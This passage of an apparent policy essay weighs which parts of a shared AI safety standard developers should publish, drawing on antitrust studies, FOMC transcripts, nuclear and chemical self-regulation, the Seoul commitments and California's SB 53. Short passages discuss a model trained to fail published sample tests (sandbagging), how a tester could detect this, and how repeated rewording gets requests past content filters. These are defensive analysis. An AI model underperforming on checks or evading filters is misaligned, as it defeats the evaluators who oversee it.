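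The three economists found little evidence that a recovery in construction or a shortage of capacity explained the increase. They concluded that publication had probably softened competition, because firms could no longer hide discounts from their rivals. In the model's terms, $L$ had become shorter. The economists only compared a few regional markets before and after publication, and they couldn't rule out every other cause. But the increase was large and came soon after publication, so their explanation is hard to dismiss.

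Chile gives a better comparison because a similar rule took effect in some regions before others. From 2012, its government required petrol stations to report their prices to a public website. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Fernando Luco, 2019) compares stations that already had to report with stations that didn't yet. Reporting raised stations' margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, by about 10 per cent on average, evidently because station owners read the website as well as drivers. The effect was weaker in places where drivers looked up prices more.

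Publishing prices can also lower them. From 2015, large Israeli supermarket chains had to put their prices online, and Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that prices then fell by 4 to 5 per cent. Journalists used the data to compare chains, and the cheaper chains used the comparisons in their advertisements. Ordinary households wouldn't check thousands of prices themselves, but they could read the comparisons. A, B and C could reasonably hope that independent researchers would compare published safety results in the same way.

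Price studies provide little evidence about agreements to produce less or to release products later. A more relevant study is *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, in which Gaurab Aryal, Federico Ciliberto and Benjamin Leyden (2022) searched transcripts of American airlines' calls with investors for mentions of "capacity discipline", roughly the idea that airlines should not add seats too fast. When all the big established airlines on a route had recently mentioned it, they offered about 2 per cent fewer seats there. The researchers found no such reduction when only some of them had. Public remarks about restraint may therefore reduce output slightly, even without a signed agreement. Developers who speak publicly about the right pace of AI should expect economists to look for a similar pattern in their release dates.

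None of these researchers studied a safety rule. Prices for petrol and concrete are easy to compare, so a seller can see at once that a rival has undercut it and respond the same day. Safeguards are harder to compare, and a developer may need months to change them, so published safety data might shorten $L$ much less than published prices did. The studies also can't show whether firms that watch one another more closely would become safer. The others might improve to match the safest firm, or the safest might notice that it is spending more than it needs to. In Denmark, Chile and Israel, the authorities made firms disclose the prices they actually charged, not the terms of an agreement, so the findings bear on whether A, B and C should publish their test results, and hardly at all on whether they should publish the text of their agreement.

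## Whether publication weakens or strengthens the standard

Publishing an agreement probably does little to help firms collude, but it may change what they are willing to write. Suppose firms A, B and C have decided to define their minimum safeguards by results and are choosing between two versions of the rule. The strict version requires that a model succeed in fewer than 1 of 10 hacking runs after an expert attacks its protections, and the loose version requires fewer than 3 of 10.

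### What firms will promise in public

In an example with invented numbers, the strict rule is worth 5 to each firm, because it makes an accident less likely, and the loose rule is worth 3. Each firm thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of failing to meet the strict rule and a 5 per cent chance of failing to meet the loose one. A firm that fails loses 10 if the rule is public, because customers and journalists hear of the failure, and 2 if only the other two firms know.

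If the firms publish, the strict rule is worth 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1 to each of them and the loose rule 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.5, so they choose the loose one. If they don't publish, the strict rule is worth 4.2 and the loose one 2.9, and they choose the strict one. In general, a firm prefers the strict rule only if

$$(q_s - q_l)K < B_s - B_l$$

where $B_s$ and $B_l$ are the values of the strict and loose rules, $q_s$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities of failing to meet them, and $K$ is the cost of a failure. In this example $K$ has to be below about 5.7.

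This is a reasonable argument for confidentiality, but it considers only what the firms will sign, not whether they will later comply. Suppose A finds that it can meet the strict rule only by delaying a model, at a cost of 6. It will accept the delay if the rule is public and breaking it costs 10, but not if the rule is private and breaking it costs 2. The firms might therefore break a strict rule they signed in private but keep a looser one they signed in public. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often compliance is expensive, which nobody knows in advance.

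George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about treaties in 1996. Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign, but the three political scientists argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway. If A, B and C report perfect compliance every quarter, the rule they wrote may be easy to meet.

Publication can also make the wording vaguer. Customers or a regulator may accuse a company of deception if it breaks a public promise, so its lawyers will prefer "we aim to" to "we will", and "appropriate safeguards" to a number. Vague wording weakens the standard more than a loose number would, because an outsider can see that 3 in 10 is a weak standard but can't show that a company has broken a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

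Developers may also train towards a test they know. Volkswagen did this deliberately with its diesel cars, whose software switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected the official emissions test. In 2015 US regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. AI developers can do it unintentionally, because test questions end up in the text they collect for training. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little drop. A, B and C can avoid much of this by letting only the testers see the tasks.

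### What outsiders can do with the text

Publishing a rule also lets outsiders look for gaps in it. A researcher who reads the strict rule might notice that it covers one model working alone but not fifty copies working together. A, B and C might have missed this gap, or noticed it and preferred not to mention it.

Publication also lets outsiders notice later changes. If the firms change 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 after two years, anyone who saved the first version can compare the two and ask why. The firms could change a private rule informally, without outsiders knowing. A newcomer such as firm D can also copy a published rule without negotiating with anyone, and a customer can write it into a contract.

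These benefits depend on someone reading the text and being able to act on it. They also depend on published results. Publishing the text without results can make matters worse, because if all three firms advertise that they follow the standard and customers can't see which ones do, a careless firm looks the same as a careful one and has less reason to improve.

### Publishing the negotiation

So far the firms have published only the result of their talks. Publishing the talks themselves would carry different risks. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in 2004 that people who bargain in public have a reason to take uncompromising positions, to show loyalty to those they represent. A's negotiator might think B's proposal sensible and still attack it if A's investors were going to read the transcript.

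The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides some of the best evidence on what happens when people know their discussions will become public. Its staff had recorded meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones. The transcripts therefore show how the same people spoke when they thought their discussions were private and after they knew they would be published.

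Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, for the 19 members then serving. Afterwards, when discussing what to do about interest rates, members on average asked 29 per cent fewer questions and made 16 per cent fewer statements, but spoke 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers. They had evidently begun to read out prepared speeches instead of arguing. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had warned Congress in 1993 that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

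A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because the economy changed over those eight years and, after 1993, the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short questions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with members who had about 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, on the theory that newer members still have a reputation to make. Newer members' questions fell more, by about half of the earlier average. Newer members also became less likely to disagree with Greenspan's proposals.

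But the newer members also prepared better. When members described the state of the economy early in the meeting, the newer ones cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. Their topics also became better predictors of what the rest of the committee, including Greenspan, talked about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This seems fair as a claim about influence, but members can take up a newcomer's topics and still make a poor decision, and the economists don't claim that interest-rate policy improved.

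The study has a further limit for A, B and C, because the committee had published minutes all along. It compares publishing less of a discussion with publishing more, so it can't show whether publishing a decision weakens the decision. The committee's members were also colleagues with a common task, and they became more agreeable under scrutiny. Negotiators for rival firms might become more stubborn, as Stasavage expected.

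The Bank of England has found a practical compromise. Members of its interest-rate committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. Since 2015 the Bank's policy has been to publish transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues see little harm in this, because members have done their thinking before they read their statements. A, B and C could publish each firm's written proposals and reasons while keeping their exploratory talks private. They would still want a lawyer present and a record of the private talks, in case a court asks what else they discussed.

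### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries have regulated themselves on a large scale, with very different approaches to publicity. The companies that operate nuclear power plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect and grade each plant, but INPO doesn't publish the grades. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed confidentiality among the ways it holds plants to account, along with numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates.

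Confidentiality probably makes people more honest with inspectors. In 1984 a campaign group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a set of INPO reports. According to the Department of Justice, INPO had given the regulator these reports voluntarily, and the first court to hear the case thought that releasing them would make it harder for the regulator to get such reports in future. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary of an appeals court's ruling, explains that the reports drew on candid comments from plant employees and that the regulator could withhold them. An engineer at an AI company might similarly tell an evaluator about a weak safeguard, but not if the comment would be published with the company's name.

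But the public, including people living near the plants, can miss warnings that plant operators receive. GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, found that on about 12 occasions in two years the regulator issued no public notice of a problem because INPO had already alerted the industry.

The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, was more public about its rules. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to sign up to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association.

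| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public could read | Little about individual plants | The principles and codes |
| Who checked compliance | Visiting teams of inspectors | Each company checked itself |
| Who saw the results | The plant, the industry and sometimes the regulator | The association |
| What a poor performer risked | Pressure from other operators, higher insurance costs, a report to the regulator | Gentle persuasion; expulsion in theory |

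The codes are a good example of vague public wording. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

They tested whether members became cleaner, using figures on toxic emissions that US law requires plants to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. A big plant emits more than a small one, so they then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given sector would normally emit, and took the difference:

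$$R_{it} = E_{it} - (\alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}s_{it}^2)$$

Here $E_{it}$ is the weighted emissions of plant $i$ in year $t$, $s_{it}$ is its size, and the expression in brackets is the normal amount for sector $j$. A plant with a positive $R$ was dirtier than comparable plants.

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In one of their models members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Dirtier firms were also more likely to belong to the scheme. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large improvements while improving no faster than non-members.

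Companies choose whether to join the scheme, and one might join because it already has a pollution problem, which would make the scheme look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, partly by predicting a company's membership from conditions at its other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains that local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may persuade its owner to join, but shouldn't directly change what the owner's plant in Louisiana emits. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use conditions at the New Jersey plant to separate the effect of membership in Louisiana from the company's reasons for joining.

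By this method, members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by only 4 per cent a year, so the effect is large if the estimate is right. The method would fail if companies spread cleaner techniques from one plant to another. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no difference between the two groups. Neither version provides evidence that membership reduced pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some economists find voluntary pollution schemes quite effective, so the result for Responsible Care may not apply to every such scheme.

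It doesn't even apply to everything Responsible Care did. In another 2013 paper, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership substantially reduced accidents at chemical plants. One possible reason is that an explosion costs the company a great deal and becomes widely known, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours and few people notice them. If so, developers might follow a weakly enforced standard where a failure would embarrass them immediately, but neglect it where the harm is gradual or falls on strangers.

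Neither scheme published verified results for each company, so comparing them can't show what such publication would have done, although the comparison seems at first to favour secrecy. The schemes differed much more clearly in who inspected and what consequences followed. INPO sent inspectors, while a board member of the chemical association described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association hadn't expelled any member for failing to meet the codes. King and Lenox think sanctions may explain INPO's success, and this seems a more plausible explanation than secrecy.

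The comparison is rough, though, because INPO had fewer members, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies face. Nuclear operators also depend entirely on government permission to run their plants, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes. The belief that INPO succeeded comes largely from a detailed study by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Almost every operator joined at the same time, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way the economists did for chemicals.

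INPO's example suggests that confidential findings can be enough for A, B and C if someone who reads them has the power to act. The nuclear regulator could close a plant, but a US developer needs no licence to release a model. An insurer or a large cloud company might take the regulator's place, though the firms would have to keep this from becoming an agreement to shut out competitors. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. The fear of looking like a cartel may therefore have weakened Responsible Care more than publication did.

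Outside scrutiny helped to change it. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the requirement that every member obtain independent certification to 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says a federal report attributed a direct role in the reform to his research with Lenox. King has an interest in believing this, but the research clearly put the association under pressure. The research was possible because the law required plants to disclose their emissions, and the two researchers would have learned very little from the codes alone. The reform also came about 16 years after the scheme began,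 which is a long time in AI development.

### What developers promised in Seoul

AI developers have already made a joint promise in public. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risks of a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

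Each company could choose its own thresholds, so a company that set them high enough would never have to stop. The signatories agreed to publish standards but did not agree on what the standards should require, which is roughly what one would expect if companies sign only what they are sure to meet. The commitments also let them withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

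Even so, the promise had a deadline, and outsiders could check whether companies met it. Before Seoul, only a few developers had anything like a safety framework. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published one. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had published theirs in the few days before the Paris summit. The public deadline seems to have produced frameworks that would otherwise have come later or not at all, though eight of the 20 signatories still had none.

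METR found that the frameworks shared many parts, such as capability thresholds, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later companies, some of them much smaller, could copy the structure. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers adopt published standards, although they copied the headings more readily than the more demanding parts.

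In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent just by adopting the best practice on each point from the other frameworks. Those practices were already public, so the gap between 35 and 52 per cent roughly measures how much the best-scoring company could have copied but hadn't. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limits on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development, although clauses on these points would be the easiest for an outsider to enforce.

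A low score has more than one explanation. Companies may have left out numbers because they feared being held to them in public, or because nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If nobody knows how, a private framework might be just as vague. The researchers also scored only what the companies wrote, and a company with a poor document may still behave carefully. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C. By December OpenAI had also reached a C+, a small improvement that could reflect better practice, more disclosure or a different view among the graders.

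In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked more directly at whether companies keep their promises, scoring 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that the companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and a sensible company doesn't describe its security in detail, so a company that scored zero may still have done a good deal to protect its models.

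Publication has been most useful for catching specific failures. At the Paris summit, xAI published a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. A watchdog group noticed in May 2025 that xAI had missed this deadline, and xAI published the new version in August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing at the time. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, which were worded loosely enough that both sides had a case.

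### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the dangers the company sees in its models and what it plans to do about them.

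Everyone could see the change because both versions were public. Outside researchers had quickly caught a smaller change the year before by comparing the old text with the new. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. A company that kept its policy private could have made both changes without criticism.

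Publication could also have caused the retreat in 2026. A company can quietly ignore an awkward internal rule, but once a published pledge becomes burdensome, the company must keep it, break it in public or withdraw it. The legal risk had also risen shortly before the retreat, since a Californian law in force from January 2026 penalises large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. These pressures give a company a reason to remove any promise it may not keep, which is the effect of $K$ in the example of the strict and loose rules.

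Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while rivals went ahead. The company had an obvious interest in giving that reason, but earlier evidence supports it. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic already said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI put a similar clause in its framework in April 2025. A private pledge would have put Anthropic at the same competitive disadvantage, and the company would have had less to lose by breaking it.

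Publication probably exposed the retreat and influenced its form, but competition probably caused most of it. This is a judgement about motives, and Anthropic's internal discussions might show that lawyers influenced the decision more than rivals did. It is also unclear how much safety the public lost. Anthropic's six-week delay came after it had dropped the pledge, and OpenAI paused training in September although its framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them. Both companies were responding to dangers they had just seen, which may have motivated them more than a written commitment from 2023 would have.

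The episode could still make future standards weaker. Anthropic took most of the criticism because it had promised the most, while companies that never offered to pause had no such promise to withdraw. Other developers may conclude that it's safer to promise less, though no one appears to have measured whether they have.

A shared standard would change this calculation, because A, B and C would all be making the same promise. None would look worse than the others for having tried, and A could no longer say that B and C were free to go ahead, though it could still say this about developers that hadn't signed. If firm D or a Chinese company caught up, A would be under much the same pressure as Anthropic in February 2026, and because the standard was published, everyone could see how A responded.

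## What to publish and what to hold back

Firms A, B and C can publish their standard without publishing everything connected with it. If they kept the hacking threshold secret, nobody outside the firms could judge it. But the tasks in the hacking test would lose their value soon after anyone posted them online, and A's next release date would matter more to B and C than to the public. The firms therefore have to decide item by item what to publish. They can show an item they hold back to an outside tester, an auditor or a regulator who won't pass it on.

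Developers should rarely tell their rivals more than they tell the public. If a developer shares plans with rivals that it keeps from everyone else, an investigator will ask why the rivals needed to know. Sometimes the developer will have a good answer, such as that it was warning them of an attack that also works on their models. If it has no such answer and the information is too sensitive to publish, it should show the information to a tester or regulator instead of its rivals.

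### Ten items and who should see them

| Item | Reason to publish | Reason to hold back | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Outsiders can judge whether they are too high | Attackers learn roughly which abilities the firms check | Everyone |
| Required safeguards | Customers know what they are getting | Details can help people get round them | Everyone for the required result, the tester for the details |
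| Test method | Other laboratories can repeat and criticise the test | Developers can adapt a model to it | Everyone |
| Test questions | Researchers can check that they are hard enough | Models can learn them, and some describe real attacks | The tester, then everyone once the tester retires them, if they are harmless |
| Results | Customers can see who complies | Early results reveal how a rival's next model is doing | Everyone at release, a regulator before that |
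| Minutes of meetings | Readers can check what the firms discussed | People speak less freely, and may mention secrets | Everyone for attendance and decisions, the firms' lawyers for the rest |
| List of parties | Nobody can hold an unnamed firm to a promise | A small firm may fear pressure from investors | Everyone |
| Exceptions | A hidden exception can cancel the rule | A particular case may involve a secret customer | Everyone for the wording, a regulator for sensitive cases |
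| Revisions | Outsiders can see whether the rules get weaker | A change may reveal a danger that nobody has fixed | Everyone, after a short delay if necessary |
| Release plans | Customers can prepare | Rivals can stop hurrying, or coordinate | The tester, and any agency that needs a warning |

Developers already publish some of these items individually. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the 12 frameworks published by then contain capability thresholds, and all 12 contain safeguards for deployment and a procedure for updates. Publishing a threshold usually reveals little sensitive information. For example, a terrorist would learn nothing useful from reading that one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

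The firms might be tempted to leave exceptions out of the published rule. Suppose a confidential exception lets a firm skip the safeguards when a customer urgently needs a model. If 12 models cross the threshold in a year and the firms use the exception for five, the rule covers only seven, and no reader of it would know. The firms should publish the wording of every exception and how many times they use it each year. If the urgent customer is an intelligence agency, the firms can explain that case to a regulator instead of the public.

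The timing of results also needs care. If the tester announces in January that A's unreleased model has failed the safeguards test, B can infer that A won't release it for some months, almost as if A had shared its release date. Waiting until release to publish the result avoids this, but A may already be using the model internally, and the public wouldn't hear about that risk. California's lawmakers faced the same problem when they wrote their disclosure law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they removed risk assessments of models for internal use from the public disclosure rules. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This seems a sensible compromise if the office has staff who can understand the summaries and act on them.

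### Legitimate reasons for secrecy, and how firms can abuse them

Security is the easiest reason to accept for withholding part of a standard. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model, so a developer shouldn't publish how it guards them. It can still publish how strong an attacker its defences must withstand. But the unpublished part could contain a ceiling on security. Suppose the three firms keep a confidential list of approved security measures and also agree that none of them will buy any others. The list would look like an ordinary security document, so an auditor would have to check whether it requires "at least" these measures or "only" these.

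Misuse is a related worry. If a test shows that a model can exploit a certain flaw in hospital software, the makers of the software should know before criminals do. The details of filters can also help people get past them. But firms could use this argument to hide a figure that mainly embarrasses them. Suppose they agree that filters need to catch only 80 per cent of hacking requests, that nobody will aim higher, and that the figure must stay secret because attackers might exploit it. If a filter catches a share $c$ of requests, and an attacker rewords a request $k$ times with independent results, the chance that at least one version gets through is

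$$1-c^k$$

If a filter blocks each attempt with probability $c = 0.8$, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one through. With $c = 0.99$, the chance is about 10 per cent. An attacker would soon discover a weak filter by trying it, so secrecy mostly hides the weakness from customers. The firms could publish the required percentage and withhold how the filter works.

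Keeping the tasks secret protects the hacking test from contamination (questions leaking into training data), but it also means outsiders can't judge whether the tasks are any good. If A, B and C agreed to test their safeguards only against weak attacks, each could pass with cheap safeguards and none would have a reason to improve them. An independent tester should therefore write the tasks and publish a few harmless samples. The tester can then compare each model's success on the samples with its success on secret tasks of equal difficulty. If a model fails all ten samples but succeeds at five of ten secret tasks, chance would put all five successes in the secret group less than 2 per cent of the time, so the developer may have trained the model to do badly on the samples.

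The tester can also prove later that it didn't change the secret tasks. It adds a long random number to each task and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the text gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. The tester publishes the strings before the first test. When it retires a task, it publishes the task and its random number, so anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm from a matching string that the task is the original. Researchers can then judge whether the task was hard enough.

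Companies can abuse trade secrecy more easily than the other reasons for withholding information. A has a fair claim to withhold its training methods and the cost of its safeguards, because B and C could profit from them. It has a much weaker claim to withhold a term of the agreement, since B and C have already read it. The carmakers in the AdBlue case could have called their tank sizes commercially sensitive, but the only companies with a commercial use for the figures were already discussing them with each other. A shared term can still be a trade secret, because companies can legally share one under a duty of confidence. But competitors who hide a shared term from customers and regulators can't be doing so to protect their leads over each other.

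The firms can therefore withhold facts about their own businesses much more freely than the promises they have made to one another. A promise may still need to stay secret if publishing it would reveal a weakness, as with a promise to repair a particular flaw by June. An auditor should then read the full text, and the firms should note in the published version that they left something out and why.

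### What the law requires of a single developer

California already requires developers to explain their redactions in this way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it responds when a model might pose such a risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company could probably argue that it may describe its approach to thresholds without giving a number.

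Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish the model's release date, but only by the day of release, so the law gives firms no reason to exchange release dates in advance, which clause 6 would require them to do.

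Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Preventing test contamination isn't a listed reason, but developers will seldom need it because the law requires summaries of assessments, not the test questions.

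Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026, the act closely follows California's law, including on what developers may redact. Tam adds that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which should help verify the parts of a framework that readers can't check themselves.

The EU relies more on disclosure to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, under which developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some public disclosure and gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and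 a report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In a passage that METR quotes, the code also requires risk levels to be measurable. At least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached.

The penalties for a developer that breaks its own published framework differ greatly.

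| Law | Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Maximum penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Only if the developer also breaches a duty in the Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

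The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the Californian penalty according to the severity of the violation. A developer with sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3 per cent of its sales is $600 million. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the Californian maximum from $10 million. A court would probably have to decide whether a developer that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or many. Bad publicity would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

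### Whether these laws reach an agreement between developers

None of these laws requires developers to publish an agreement with a rival, or even to disclose that one exists. They impose duties on each company separately. If A, B and C signed a secret standard, each could publish a framework that satisfied SB 53 without mentioning the other two. Complying with a disclosure law also does not make an agreement legal under antitrust law.

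SB 53 can still affect a shared standard indirectly. A framework has to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and a standard that three of the largest developers follow might well become one. If A writes into its framework that it will follow the shared standard, breaking the standard also breaks the framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. A, B and C would then not have to punish one another for violations. They would also have to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, so it would be easy to notice if all three made the same change in the same week.

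The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Suppose A claims on its website that it always adopts the strongest practical safeguards, while a private clause forbids it to spend more than B and C. The attorney general could argue that the claim is misleading, although the law has no provision on such ceilings. This would be an untested use of SB 53, and someone would first have to discover the private clause.

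### The Paris call and Australia's proposal

Two announcements in November 2026 pointed towards more disclosure. On 9 November, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris call, a diplomatic declaration promoted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers of frontier models to disclosing "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". It doesn't specify who should receive this information or when. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include methods for attacking models to find weaknesses, tools for measuring them, and test results.

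The declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive". If one developer treats its exact scores as sensitive and another doesn't, readers can't compare them, even if both use the same format. The signatories could solve this by agreeing on a list of what everyone will publish, much like the table of ten items. They would need similar care in choosing what goes into the repository, because a general method for attacking a model is useful to researchers, but a prompt that still works is also useful to criminals.

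The Paris call comes closer to a shared standard than any of the three laws. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework and technical standards for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including directly between AI companies. The call doesn't mention competition law, and companies shouldn't treat a sentence about sharing incidents as permission to exchange release dates.

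Its publication also shows why a standard should have dated versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian text calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and both the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list. The Canadian page mentions that the statement is being updated, but readers have to compare the texts to find the extra word. A, B and C could avoid such confusion with version numbers and a list of changes.

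*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no penalties and, unlike the Seoul commitments, no deadline for publishing anything. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when the call came out.

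Australia's proposal of 10 November would be binding, but it is less developed. The government plans to make frontier AI companies that operate in the country maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists disclosure of these frameworks as a requirement. Companies would also have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and adapt to new rules. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties".

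The government has not yet decided how large those penalties would be, how to define a frontier company, or how to protect commercial secrets during an independent evaluation. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. The announced duties would fall on individual companies, and the announcement does not mention agreements between them.

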